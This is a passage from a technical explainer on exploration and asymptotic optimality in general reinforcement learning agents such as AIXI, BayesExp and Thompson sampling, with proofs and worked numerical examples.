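In the environment μ for this proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. Suppose that a deterministic policy goes down at every step from t to 2t − 1. At a step s in this run, the rest of the run has a share of 1 − s/(2t) of the remaining weight, so the gap is at least 1/4 × (1 − s/(2t)). This is at least 1/16 during the first half of the run, which makes up about a quarter of all the steps up to the end of the run. The average gap from the first step to the end of the run is therefore at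 least about 1/64.

If such runs happened infinitely often, the average would return to about 1/64 infinitely often, and the policy would not be weakly optimal. So there is again a step T after which the policy never starts a run of this length. In the twin ν, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2. "Down" gives 1/4 until the agent has gone down at every step from t to 2t − 1 for some t ≥ T, and gives 1 from then on. The policy never receives the reward of 1, so its value is at most 1/2.

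Going down for ever from step t earns 1/4 on the first half of the weight and 1 on the second half, which gives the value

1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/8.

The gap is therefore at least 5/8 − 1/2 = 1/8 at every step from T on, and its average cannot go to zero.

Reducing the reward lost to exploration does not help. If "down" gives a reward of 1/2 − ε before the lock opens, the gap in ν is at least 1/4 − ε/2, a bound that increases as ε shrinks and is 0.24 when ε = 0.02. In μ, a long run then loses much less reward, but it still brings the average gap back to at least about ε/16, a fixed positive number.

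Lattimore and Hutter expected the result to hold for other discount functions whose horizon grows in proportion to t. Lattimore proved a general version in his 2013 doctoral thesis. As Leike reports, no deterministic policy is weakly optimal if H(t, ε)/t does not go to zero for some ε. This covers power discounting, where γ(t) = t^(−β) with β > 1. The thesis also shows that weakly optimal agents exist when the horizon grows steadily but more slowly than t. Bursts of exploration can then last an entire effective horizon and still take up a vanishing share of the agent's time.

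### What randomisation changes

The proof of part 1 relies on determinism to infer a large gap from a long run of downs. If the policy is deterministic, the whole run is already certain at its first step, so the value at that step includes the whole loss. If a randomised policy is unlikely to continue the run, the gap at the first step is small, even when the run does happen. Such a policy can therefore make long runs infinitely often while its gap goes to zero. There is then no step T after which it stops exploring, so the proof cannot construct ν.

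A randomized agent can be strongly optimal in the class consisting of A and the environments Bₖ, where no deterministic policy is, at least under geometric discounting with factor 0.9. One such agent tries with probability 1/t at step t until it receives a reward of 1, and then tries forever. In A, its gap at step t is at most 0.6/t, which goes to zero. It averages about 14 attempts in the first million steps and, with probability 1, makes infinitely many overall. In Bₖ, one of these attempts eventually succeeds, and the agent acts optimally from then on.

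But the agent may notice a change very late. The chance that it makes no attempt from step k through step n is (k − 1)/n. If the environment changes at step 1,001, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of not having noticed by the end of step 10,000 and a 1 per cent chance by the end of step 100,000. It discovers the change with probability 1, but the expected waiting time is infinite.

The locks in part 1 open only after several downs in a row, so the agent has to explore a little more. With a discount factor of 0.9, a run takes three downs. An agent that goes down with probability 1/t completes a run from step t with a probability of about 1/t³. These probabilities have a finite sum, so the agent almost certainly completes only finitely many runs and may miss the change. If it instead goes down with probability 1/ln t (from step 3 on), the probability of a single down still goes to zero, but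 the probabilities of complete runs have an infinite sum for every fixed run length. The agent then completes infinitely many runs with probability 1. It has to choose at random separately at each step, because committing to a whole run with one random choice would create a gap of more than 1/8 every time that choice was down.

The difference between deterministic and randomised policies comes partly from how their value is calculated. Suppose that someone takes the agent that makes attempts with probability 1/t, tosses all its coins in advance and writes the results into its program. The new policy is deterministic, and in A it takes the same actions and earns the same rewards as the original would with those tosses. Yet its gap is at least 0.06 at each of its infinitely many attempts, because every coming attempt counts as certain when its value is calculated.

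Lattimore and Hutter wrote in their introduction that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring, which is false for randomised policies. Their abstract's claim that "no agent" can be strongly optimal also goes beyond what Theorem 8 proves. In 2016, Leike and colleagues limited the impossibility result to deterministic policies and called the stochastic case an open question. Cohen and colleagues answered it in 2019 with a randomised agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, provided that its horizon is bounded.

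The weak guarantee depends much less on this distinction. The agent that Lattimore and Hutter construct for geometric discounting is randomised, but they explain that, with some technical effort, one can replace its coin tosses with fixed sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. The resulting deterministic policy is still weakly optimal in deterministic environments, because exploration that takes a vanishing share of the time has little effect on the average, whether or not it is predictable.

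### Far-sighted agents and optimality in mean

Leike and colleagues proved that their Thompson-sampling agent is optimal in mean without any condition on the horizon. Their theorem therefore covers the weights 1/(t(t+1)), for which part 3 rules out weak optimality. The two results are compatible because the agent is randomised and because optimality in mean does not imply weak optimality.

A simple policy for the environments of part 3 illustrates both reasons. At each step 2^k, from k = 1 on, the agent chooses with probability 1/k to go down until step 2^(k+1) − 1, and otherwise goes up for that whole block. Its runs follow the same pattern as the blocks in the first section, whose gap vanishes in mean but not on average over time. If the agent completes a run, it goes down once more to check whether the reward has changed, and if it receives 1, it goes down forever. With probability 1,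 the agent makes infinitely many complete runs in μ and unlocks the reward in ν.

The policy is optimal in mean because the expected gap goes to zero in both environments. Over time, the agent becomes less likely to be in a run at any given step in μ, and more likely to have unlocked the reward in ν. But each run in μ brings the average gap back to at least about 1/64, so the policy does not meet the weak guarantee.

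No deterministic policy can be optimal in mean in all computable environments. In deterministic environments, such a policy's expected gap equals its actual gap, so optimality in mean is the same as strong optimality, which part 1 rules out under every computable discount function.

Part 3 does not show that far-sighted randomised agents must fail the weak guarantee either. An agent can divide each block into m equal pieces and toss a fair coin before each piece. It goes down while the coin comes up heads, and after the first tails it goes up for the rest of the block. One piece carries at most 1/m of the remaining weight, and the expected loss from all later pieces, in this block and in future ones, is of the same order, so the gap in μ is at most about 1/m. By contrast, an agent that tosses a new coin at every step will almost never complete a run of t downs, and one that commits to the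 whole run loses too much value each time.

The agent completes the whole run with probability 2^(−m). If m in block k is log₂ k rounded down, this probability is at least 1/k, so the agent still completes infinitely many runs with probability 1. Since m also grows without limit, the gap in μ goes to zero. With the same rule for recognising a reward of 1, the policy is strongly optimal for μ and all its twins, a family for which no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. The method is very slow, because m is only 4 at step 65,536 and does not reach 8 until step 2^256.

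The table shows what these results establish for the class of all deterministic computable environments when the discount function is computable. Every policy that meets one of the guarantees in the table is uncomputable.

| Guarantee | Deterministic policies | Randomised policies |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | impossible | possible with a bounded horizon, unsettled otherwise |
| In mean | impossible | possible with any discount function |
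| Weak | possible if the horizon grows steadily but more slowly than t, impossible if it keeps pace with t | possible if the horizon grows steadily but more slowly than t, unsettled if it keeps pace with t |

Cohen and colleagues "tenuously suspect" that strong optimality is impossible for agents with an unbounded horizon in the class of all computable environments. A proof would need different environments from those in part 3, because a randomised policy can handle those. They say the difficulty is that the agent's horizon may grow faster than its ability to predict further ahead.

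## How do Lattimore and Hutter's bursts of exploration work?

The weak guarantee allows an agent to explore forever, as long as the fraction of its time spent exploring tends to zero. In 2011, Lattimore and Hutter constructed an agent for deterministic computable environments and geometric discounting. It explores in bursts of random actions. A later agent, BayesExp, also handles stochastic environments and growing horizons. During a burst, it follows the plan from which it expects to learn the most, rather than acting at random.

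### Random bursts

The 2011 agent has no prior. It works through a list μ₁, μ₂, μ₃, … of all deterministic computable environments. An environment on the list is consistent if it would have produced every percept so far in response to the agent's actions. The agent uses the first consistent environment as its model. In the simplest version it has two actions, and at each step t it follows three rules:

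- With probability 1/t, it starts a burst of about log t steps.
- During a burst, it chooses every action by tossing a fair coin.
- Outside bursts, it takes the action that is optimal in its model.

Lattimore and Hutter do not specify the base of the logarithm. With natural logarithms, the agent starts about 14 bursts in the first million steps and explores on about 95 of those steps (the sum of (ln t)/t). It explores on about 215 of the first billion steps.

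Theorem 11 of the 2011 paper states that this agent meets the weak guarantee with probability 1. The proof first shows that the agent changes its model only finitely many times. A percept that contradicts an environment rules it out permanently, so the agent only moves down the list, and it never moves past the true environment μ, which is always consistent with its percepts. The final model ν fits everything that ever happens to the agent, but it need not be μ, because it may be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

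Now suppose that ν's optimal policy performs badly enough that its gap, averaged over time, keeps returning to 0.4. Whenever the average is that high, at least a quarter of the steps so far were bad steps, meaning steps with a gap of 0.2 or more. Otherwise the average would be below 1/4 + 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.4.

Bad steps are common enough for bursts to start at them. The argument uses a series of times at which the average is at least 0.4, each at least eight times as late as the one before. By such a time n, at least n/4 steps have been bad, and at most n/8 of them came before the previous time in the series. That leaves at least n/8 new bad steps, and a burst starts at each with probability at least 1/n. The expected number of bursts that start at bad steps therefore grows by at least 1/8 each time. It grows without bound, and with probability 1 infinitely many bursts start at bad steps.

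The bursts can miss rarer mistakes. If the gap opened only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected number of bursts at those steps would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and the agent might never explore at the later ones. The weak guarantee still holds despite these errors.

A burst at a bad step can expose the model. With a discount factor of 0.9, the next 22 steps carry all but 0.098 of the remaining weight. Compare two plans for these steps, the best plan in μ and the best plan in ν. If ν predicted the correct percepts for both, it could misjudge each plan only by the rewards that come later, which are worth less than 0.1. Its advice would then cost less than 0.2. At a bad step, ν must therefore mispredict at least one of the two plans, and a burst that happens to consist of exactly those actions contradicts it. (Lattimore and Hutter's lemma considers only the best plan in μ, which leaves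 out a model that overrates its own plan. The comparison of both plans closes this hole.)

Every sufficiently long burst that starts at a bad step has the same positive chance of playing the revealing sequence. If there were infinitely many such bursts, then with probability 1 one of them would play the sequence and contradict ν. But ν is the final model, so nothing ever contradicts it. The average gap of ν's policy therefore cannot keep returning to 0.4, and the same argument excludes every other positive number.

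The agent follows that policy most of the time. A burst lowers the agent's value during the burst and for some 22 steps beforehand, because that value includes the coming losses. This affects about 400 of the first million steps. The number of affected steps among the first n grows roughly like the square of ln n, so their share of all steps goes to zero, and so does the agent's own average gap.

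### How long the agent may have to wait

The theorem sets no limit on the time this takes, and the proof suggests that it can be very long. In the example with a discount factor of 0.9 and an average gap of 0.4, a burst must last about 22 steps. Bursts become that long only when ln t reaches 22, after roughly 3.6 billion steps. Lattimore and Hutter count both ends of the interval, so each burst then requires 23 coin tosses and succeeds with probability 2^(−23), or about 1 in 8 million.

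Even if every exploratory step started a fresh attempt, the agent would need about 8 million exploratory steps. It completes (ln n)²/2 of them by step n, so n would have about 1,800 digits. With base-2 logarithms, the bursts become long enough after 4.2 million steps, but the chance of success stays the same. An environment is much easier if a shorter sequence reveals it.

Lattimore and Hutter expected the theorem to extend "without great difficulty" to horizons that grow no faster than a multiple of log t. They would lengthen the bursts and change the probability of starting one. But uniformly random actions cannot achieve this for every multiple. If the revealing sequence has c ln t steps, a random sequence matches it with probability 2^(−c ln t), which equals t^(−0.69c). When c exceeds 1.44, the sum of these probabilities over all t is finite, so even an agent that only explored might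 never find the sequence.

The random bursts also never stop, even when the agent has nothing left to learn. Another problem is that the agent's test of consistency is useless in stochastic environments. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time can both produce any finite series of tosses, so the agent could never rule out the wrong one. Lattimore and Hutter thought that adding bursts of exploration would make AIXI weakly optimal too. A Bayesian agent like AIXI avoids both problems because it has a posterior instead of a single model and can calculate how much a burst would change that posterior.

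### Expected information gain

The entropy of the posterior measures how uncertain the agent is about its environment:

Ent(w) = −Σ w(ν) ln w(ν),

where the sum runs over the environments in the class. It is zero when one environment has all the weight. For two equally likely environments it is ln 2, or about 0.693. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.) Leike defines the information gain over a period as the entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end.

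The agent can work out the expected gain of a policy π before following it. Over the next k steps after a history h, the gain is

G(π, k, h) = Σ w(ν | h) × KL(ν, ξ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ν, ξ) measures how much the mixture's predictions for those k steps differ from ν's when the agent follows π. It is the expected value, under ν, of ln(ν(e)/ξ(e)), where e is the sequence of percepts. A policy is therefore informative if its consequences differ among the environments that the agent still considers plausible. The same number is the average KL divergence from the old posterior to the new one.

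*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* explains why such a calculation makes sense for a Bayesian. The agent can predict that its beliefs will change but not in which direction, because if it could predict the direction, it would have changed them already.

In the earlier example of two equally likely environments that pay a reward with probability 0.8 and 0.5, the two divergences are 0.054 and 0.047, so the agent expects to gain 0.051 nats of information from the next reward. This is a small part of its uncertainty of 0.693 nats, because a single reward is weak evidence about the reward probability.

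The next reward is much less predictable than this suggests. Its entropy under the mixture is 0.647, of which only 0.051 comes from uncertainty about which environment is the true one. The other 0.596 is noise that would remain even if the agent knew the true environment. An agent that seeks unpredictable percepts counts this noise as well as the uncertainty about the environment.

Laurent Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents did this. In a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he says that his 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments and might otherwise stare at a detuned television forever. Leike notes that the two kinds of agent coincide in deterministic environments, because all unpredictability there comes from not knowing the environment.

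Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, solve the problem with an agent that maximises expected information gain and ignores reward. They show that the agent does not treat noise as information. According to Leike, it also learns the value of actions it does not take, because it never has to weigh exploration against reward. Implementing such an agent requires only a small change, since it differs from the ordinary Bayes-optimal agent only in its utility function (*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2017).

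### The BayesExp rule

Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, his doctoral thesis of 2013, combined the knowledge-seeking agent with AIXI. Leike restates the resulting agent, BayesExp, for a countable class of environments. Its designer chooses a falling sequence of positive thresholds ε₁, ε₂, … that goes to zero. At step t, the agent then applies the following rule:

1. Calculate the highest expected information gain that any policy achieves over the next H(t, εₜ) steps.
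2. If this gain exceeds εₜ, follow the most informative policy for all H(t, εₜ) steps.
3. Otherwise, take one Bayes-optimal step and return to the calculation.

The threshold εₜ also sets the length of a burst. Each burst lasts one effective horizon, so rewards that come after it would add less than εₜ to the agent's value. Under geometric discounting with factor 0.9, a burst lasts 22 steps at a threshold of 0.1, 44 steps at 0.01 and 66 steps at 0.001.

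### Why exploration becomes rare

BayesExp explores less and less because there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain of a burst is the expected fall in entropy. Entropy starts at Ent(w) and cannot drop below zero, so the expected total gain of all bursts under the mixture ξ is at most Ent(w). If Ent(w) is finite, the total gain is finite with probability 1 under ξ. This also holds in the true environment μ, because any event with probability 0 under ξ has probability 0 under μ.

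Let C be this sum in a particular run. Every burst that starts by step n has an expected gain of more than εₙ, since the thresholds fall, so there are fewer than C/εₙ such bursts. If the horizon never shrinks, each of them lasts at most H(n, εₙ) steps. The share of exploratory steps up to n is therefore at most

C × H(n, εₙ)/(n × εₙ).

If the discount factor is 0.9, εₜ = 1/√t and C = 1, the agent starts fewer than 1,000 bursts in the first million steps, none longer than 66 steps, so it explores at most 6.6 per cent of the time. Over the first billion steps, the maximum is 0.3 per cent.

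### Why the remaining steps are good

When BayesExp exploits, no policy has an expected information gain above εₜ. This gain is a posterior-weighted average of divergences that are never negative, so the true environment's term in that average, w(μ | h) × KL(μ, ξ), is also at most εₜ. The divergence for μ is therefore at most εₜ/w(μ | h) under every policy. With probability 1, the posterior weight w(μ | h) does not approach zero, so this bound approaches zero as εₜ does.

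Pinsker's inequality turns the bound on divergence into a bound on values. For every policy, the values in μ and in ξ differ by at most

d = √(εₜ/(2w(μ | h))) + εₜ,

where the last term covers rewards beyond the horizon. The Bayes-optimal policy is the best one in ξ, and ξ misjudges both it and the best policy in μ by at most d, so its gap in μ is at most 2d. If μ has a posterior weight of 1/2, this limit is 0.065 at a threshold of 0.001 and 0.006 at a threshold of 0.00001.

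BayesExp exploits only when its mixture makes good predictions for every policy, including the best one in the true environment μ. AIXI lacks this safeguard, and its mixture is only guaranteed to become accurate about the policy it follows.

Even at a step where the agent exploits, its own value can be low because a burst is likely to start soon. This cannot happen too often. If many steps had a substantial probability of a burst within the horizon, many bursts would occur, which is impossible because there is only a finite amount of information to gain.

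### Conditions on prior, threshold and horizon

The argument requires a prior that has finite entropy and gives μ positive weight. AIXI's prior, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), has infinite entropy. This is because, up to a constant factor, it gives every environment at least as much weight as any computable prior does, and some computable priors have infinite entropy. Squaring the weights and rescaling them makes the entropy finite. Ten extra bits of program length then divide the weight by about a million instead of a thousand.

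The thresholds εₜ have to fall to zero, but slowly enough that H(t, εₜ)/εₜ grows more slowly than t. Otherwise, the bound on the share of exploratory steps would not go to zero. Under geometric discounting, εₜ = 1/√t satisfies this condition, but εₜ = 1/t falls too fast.

Suitable thresholds exist if, for each fixed ε, the horizon H(t, ε) never decreases and grows more slowly than t. BayesExp therefore works for far longer horizons than random bursts do. If the horizon grows as fast as t, a single burst can take up most of the agent's steps so far, and the average gap may never converge. This is consistent with the impossibility result for deterministic policies under such discounting.

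### The version for finite classes

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat* credits Lattimore and Hutter with first presenting BayesExp and Leike with updating it. The version in Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014) differs considerably from the one Leike restates. Lattimore and Hutter's version is for a finite class of K environments, with an acceptable gap η and an acceptable probability of failure δ fixed in advance.

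| | 2014 algorithm | Leike's restatement |
|---|---|---|
| Environment class | finite | countable |
| Prior | equal weights | positive weights with finite entropy |
| Reason to explore | a remaining environment disagrees too much with the mixture | expected information gain is too high |
| Threshold | fixed | falls to zero |
| Policies for exploration | the best ones for the mixture and for each remaining environment | all policies |
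| Discounting | geometric | any with a horizon that grows more slowly than t |
| Guarantee | limit on the number of bad steps | weak asymptotic optimality |

The 2014 algorithm measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two environments give to the same event. It explores for a horizon of d steps whenever this distance exceeds η/4. For each environment, it keeps a running total of the squared distances and discards the environment when the total gets too large. It rarely discards the true environment, because the mixture's predictions converge to the truth quickly enough to keep that environment's total small.

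In exchange for the stronger assumptions, the algorithm has a guarantee with numbers in it. On the scale from 0 to 1, and with a discount factor g, the gap exceeds η on at most

416 × K × d × ln(4K/δ²)/η²

steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, where d = ln(η/12)/ln g. Lattimore and Hutter also construct finite classes in which no algorithm can do much better.

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives a reward of 1 with a probability slightly above 1/2. The second action becomes slightly worse than the first after a number of steps that depends on the environment. Taking the first action provides no information about the second, so the agent has to test the second again in every period in which it might have changed.

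The limit grows in proportion to K, so it doesn't apply to an infinite class. Lattimore and Hutter note that no uniform limit is possible for countable classes, but asymptotic results are possible.

### The two-environment example

In environments A and B from the section on AIXI, "safe" always gives a reward of 0.6, while "try" always gives 0 in A and 1 in B. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a prior weight of 0.1 on B, AIXI plays "safe" forever.

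If the 2011 agent has A first on its list but is in B, it starts by playing "safe". The result of its first exploratory "try" contradicts A, and from then on it plays "try" outside bursts. Step t is exploratory with probability at least 1/t, and half of the exploratory actions are "try", so the chance that the agent has not played "try" within 1,000 steps is less than 2 per cent. If B comes first on the list and the agent is in A, a single "try" corrects its model in the same way.

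The bursts continue after the agent has found the right model. In A, the agent loses an average reward of 0.3 per exploratory step, or about 29 in total over the first million steps. The gap at the start of a burst is about 0.23 when the burst lasts 14 steps, and it approaches 0.3 as the bursts lengthen. The agent therefore fails the strong guarantee even in a class of two environments, although its average gap goes to zero.

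BayesExp can stop exploring. With a weight of 0.1 on B, the entropy is 0.325, and a single "try" would remove all of it. If the thresholds are 1/√t, the agent first explores at step 10, when the threshold falls to 0.316. The burst lasts 11 steps, although a single "try" shows which environment the agent is in. No policy is informative after that, so the agent may take any actions for the rest of the burst and lose up to 6.6 units of reward in A. It then exploits for ever and is optimal.

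A more pessimistic prior delays exploration but does not prevent it. If B has a weight of 0.001, the entropy is 0.0079, and the agent explores at about step 16,000.

The 2014 algorithm starts with equal weights and takes longer to stop. For η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, its bursts last 53 steps. The mixture identifies the real environment after the first burst, but the false environment stays in the class until its running total exceeds 8.07. Each further burst adds 1, so the algorithm needs eight more. In A it spends all 424 of these steps on "try", with no reward. This is still far below the general limit of about 140 million steps here. As Lattimore and Hutter point out, the large constant comes from the analysis, and the algorithm can be much faster in easy cases such as this one.

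### Late changes and traps

BayesExp has to explore forever when a change can come arbitrarily late. In the earlier environments Bₖ, "try" gives a reward of 0 before step k and 1 from then on. If A has a prior weight of 1/2 and each Bₖ has 1/(2k(k+1)), the entropy of the prior is finite. In A, every burst of "try" rules out the Bₖ whose change would have happened by then, which leaves the agent less to learn. But some information always remains, and the threshold falls towards zero, so another burst always follows.

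With thresholds of 1/√t, the intervals between bursts become very long. If one burst ends at step 1,000, the next starts at about step 18,000 and the one after that at about 2.8 million. An agent in B₂₀₀₀₀ would miss the higher reward for more than 2.7 million steps. The 2011 agent would have less than a 1 per cent chance of going that long without starting a burst. If the thresholds fell faster, BayesExp would explore sooner but also explore more overall.

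These bursts also rule out the strong guarantee, because in A the agent's gap is close to 0.6 each time it has just committed to a long run of "try", which happens infinitely often.

Information gain does not account for the reward an agent may lose by experimenting. Orseau and colleagues report that their knowledge-seeking agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, presumably because it could learn little once trapped. But a trap can itself be informative. In the three-environment example, a trap with a prior weight of 0.12 keeps AIXI from playing "try". BayesExp can learn which of the three environments it is in by playing "try" once and then "safe", for a total information gain of 0.905. With thresholds of 1/√t, it runs this experiment at step 2, despite estimating a 12 per cent chance that it will never receive another reward.

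## What does Thompson sampling guarantee in general environments?

BayesExp explores wherever it expects to learn something, whether or not the knowledge could raise its reward. Thompson sampling instead draws one environment at random from the posterior and acts for a while as if that environment were real. William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. Leike and colleagues extended it to arbitrary countable classes of environments in 2016.

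### The algorithm

The designer chooses a falling sequence of thresholds εₜ that goes to zero. The agent then repeats two steps:

1. Draw an environment ρ from the current posterior.
2. Follow the optimal policy of ρ for one effective horizon, H(t, εₜ) steps.

We call each such period a block. The agent keeps updating its posterior during a block but uses it only for the next draw.

*On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) contrasts Thompson sampling with the Bayes-optimal agent. The Bayes-optimal agent averages over environments and then finds the best policy for that average, whereas Thompson sampling finds the best policy for each environment and averages over those policies. An environment with a posterior weight of 0.1 may have no effect on what the Bayes-optimal agent does, but a Thompson sampling agent draws it with probability 0.1 and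 then follows its best policy.

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun suggested in 2010 that a general agent should draw a new environment at every step. Leike and colleagues have the agent commit to each draw for a whole horizon, because a reward may lie at the end of a long path. Suppose that the path takes 22 steps, that environments with the reward have a total weight of 0.1, and that in all others it is optimal to turn back at once. An agent that commits to its draws will complete the path after a tenth of them. An agent that redraws at every step has to draw a favourable environment 22 times in a row, which happens with probability 10^(−22).

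### The two-environment example

The action "safe" gives a reward of 0.6 in both environments A and B, while "try" gives 0 in A and 1 in B. The discount factor is 0.9 and B has a prior weight of 0.1. With thresholds of 1/√t, the Thompson agent draws an environment at steps 1, 2, 6, 15, 28, 44 and so on. Each draw selects B with probability 0.1, in which case the agent plays "try". If it draws A, it plays "safe", which leaves its beliefs unchanged, so the next draw has the same chance of selecting B.

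On average, the agent first draws B on its tenth draw, which takes place at step 125. By step 1,000 it has made 39 draws, and there is a 1.6 per cent chance that it has not yet tried B.

If the agent is in B, its first "try" shows this, and it acts optimally from then on. If it is in A, the first "try" rules out B, but the agent still follows B's policy to the end of the block. In a block that starts at step 125, it makes 23 failed attempts and loses 13.8 units of reward. It never draws B again. The agent therefore meets even the strong guarantee in this small class.

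A more pessimistic prior only delays exploration. If B has a weight of 0.001, the agent needs 1,000 draws on average to get B, and the thousandth draw comes at about step 46,000. A possible trap doesn't prevent exploration either. In the three-environment example, B has a weight of 0.264, so the agent needs about four draws on average to get it. The agent then plays "try", because B's optimal policy doesn't account for the trap.

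### Why the drawn policy becomes nearly optimal

Leike sorts the environments into three groups. Those in the first have optimal policies that also do well in the true environment μ. Those in the second predict more reward than the agent can get in μ, and they lose weight when the agent follows their optimal policies and gets less than they predicted. Those in the third predict too little reward. An environment in this group can correctly predict everything that happens under its own optimal policy, as A does when the agent is in B and plays "safe". It loses weight only when the agent draws an environment from the first group and gets more reward than the third group predicted was possible.

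This reasoning is easy to make exact in deterministic environments. In stochastic ones, a low reward may just be bad luck, so the proof of Theorem 4 in the 2016 paper uses total variation distance instead. It fixes two small numbers, β for the error in values and δ for the probability of failure. At a step where the agent makes a draw, the argument runs as follows:

1. **The posterior settles.** Under the mixture, the expected weight of an environment after the next percept equals its present weight. Bounded quantities with this property converge with probability 1. Eventually, a finite set of surviving environments holds more than 1 − δ of the weight, and their weights barely move. The true environment is one of them. Let c be the smallest weight that any of them ever has.
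2. **Predictions under the agent's own policy become accurate.** Let F be the posterior-weighted average distance between each environment's predictions for the agent's entire future and those of the mixture. A theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins from 1962 implies that the mixture's predictions converge to those of whichever environment is true. The expected value of F in μ is at most 1/w(μ) times its expected value under the mixture, and both go to zero. From some step on, F is below δβc² with high probability.
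3. **Most environments agree with the mixture.** F is an average, so the environments that differ from the mixture by βc² or more have a total weight below δ. The proof allows 4δ, because it compares posteriors from different steps. It chooses δ small enough that μ weighs more than 4δ, so μ must be among the environments that agree. Any other such environment ρ differs from μ by less than 2βc².
4. **The surviving environments' own policies pass the same test.** The agent follows the optimal policy of any given survivor for one block with probability at least c, and for two blocks in a row with probability at least about c². If μ and ρ disagreed about the results of that policy, at least a fraction c² of the disagreement would appear in the predictions for the agent's own behaviour. For the optimal policies of μ and ρ, the two environments therefore differ by less than 2β.
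5. **Similar predictions mean similar values.** Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the values within the horizon differ by less than 2β. Later rewards add at most εₜ, which is below β by then, for a total of 3β.

Write π(ν) for the optimal policy of ν, and leave out the history. Using the last step twice gives

V∗(μ) < V(π(μ), ρ) + 3β ≤ V∗(ρ) + 3β = V(π(ρ), ρ) + 3β < V(π(ρ), μ) + 6β.

The drawn policy π(ρ) is thus within 6β of the best policy for μ, except with probability at most 6δ. The bound can fail if the conditions in the first two steps don't hold (probability δ), if the draw misses the survivors (δ), or if it selects an environment that disagrees with the mixture (4δ). Since β and δ can be as small as we like, the expected gap at the draws goes to zero.

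For β = δ = 0.01, the drawn policy is within 0.06 of the optimum with probability at least 94 per cent. If c is 0.1, this guarantee holds only once F has fallen below one millionth, and the proof gives no bound on how long that takes.

The fourth step fails for AIXI, because AIXI need not follow the optimal policy of any environment it is uncertain about. Unlike BayesExp, the Thompson agent does not require the prior to have finite entropy or the horizon to grow slowly. Under further conditions, optimality in mean also implies that regret grows more slowly than time, as the section on permanent mistakes explains.

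### Between two draws

Leike and colleagues apply this argument at every time step, but it can fail in the middle of a block. Its fourth step requires that the agent might be following any survivor's policy. After the agent has acted for a while, its history may show which policy it drew, and it then has no chance of following any other until the next draw.

With some threshold sequences, this makes the theorem false as stated. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and the thresholds are 1/t². The class consists of two environments, P and Q, in which every reward is 1/2 until step 10. At each later draw, at step t, the agent chooses "left" or "right" for the coming block:

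- "Left" first pays 1 with probability 1/2 + 5/t in P and 1/2 − 5/t in Q, and otherwise 0. It then pays 1/2 per step.
- "Right" pays 1/2 per step. In the second half of the block, the agent may press a button at each step, which pays 1 in P and 0 in Q instead of the 1/2.

The second half of a block has less than 1/t of the discount weight at its start. The button can therefore add less than 1/(2t) to the value in P, while "left" adds 0.1 × 5/t = 1/(2t). The best policy in P goes left, and the best policy in Q goes right and does not press the button, so the agent never presses it.

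The payoffs of "left" in P and Q become similar so quickly that the agent never determines which environment it is in. Q keeps a positive weight, and the agent goes right in a positive share of its blocks. If it is in P, it forgoes a reward of 1/2 per step for the second half of each such block. During most of these steps the gap is close to 1/2, so neither the expected gap nor the average gap over time goes to zero.

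Keeping ε fixed, for example at 0.1, repairs the theorem. The remaining discount weight at every step of a block is then at least a tenth of what it was at the draw, so the expected gap is at most ten times the gap at the draw. Rewards after the block now matter more, but the agent may draw the same environment several times in a row. With probability about c³, it does so for three blocks, after which less than a thousandth of the weight remains. The fourth step of the proof therefore holds for any fixed number of blocks, and the agent is optimal in mean for every countable class and every discount function.

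The falling thresholds also work in deterministic environments. The survivors eventually agree exactly about the policies that the agent tests, so they don't differ slightly as P and Q do.

### Why the agent fails the strong guarantee

The 2016 paper describes a class of deterministic environments in which the agent keeps making mistakes of a fixed size. In the true environment, ν∞, the agent starts in a home state where action β pays 1/2 and action α pays nothing and leads away. After one α, the agent can return home with β, again without a reward. A second α adds at least one more step without reward. The other environments, ν₁, ν₂ and so on, look the same at first, but in νₖ a path to a higher reward opens after step k, and the agent reaches that path by taking α twice.

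Before step k, νₖ and ν∞ behave identically. After that, νₖ keeps at least its prior weight until the agent takes α twice, so each draw has at least a fixed chance of selecting it. With probability 1, the agent eventually takes α twice and rules out every environment whose path should have opened by then. Environments whose paths open later remain possible, so the process never ends.

After the first α, the best course is to go straight home, which gives no reward for one step and 1/2 per step from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of this course is 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45. The agent has instead committed to a second α and goes at least two steps without reward, so the agent's value is at most 0.81 × 1/2 = 0.405. It therefore falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often.

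The mistakes are larger in the class consisting of A and the environments Bₖ, where "try" gives a reward of 0 before step k and 1 from then on. If the agent is in A and draws a Bₖ with k no later than the current step, it plays "try" for the entire block. If the blocks grow longer over time, the gap after the first failed attempt approaches 0.6.

Such blocks become rare. Let A have prior weight 1/2 and each Bₖ weight 1/(2k(k+1)), as before. If the agent last tried at step 1,000, the chance that a later draw leads it to try again at once stays below 1 in 1,000. Because this probability falls, the expected gap can vanish while the mistakes continue.

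### Drawing at every step

In these examples, the agent would do better if it could reconsider immediately. Leike and colleagues expect a version that redraws at every step to be strongly optimal, under strong assumptions about the discount function. Leike repeats the conjecture in his thesis and adds that redrawing so often would be very inefficient in practice. Neither work proves the conjecture. Ortega and Braun showed earlier that the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the optimal policy with probability 1, but their result covers only finite classes and needs two strong assumptions, one of them similar to ergodicity.

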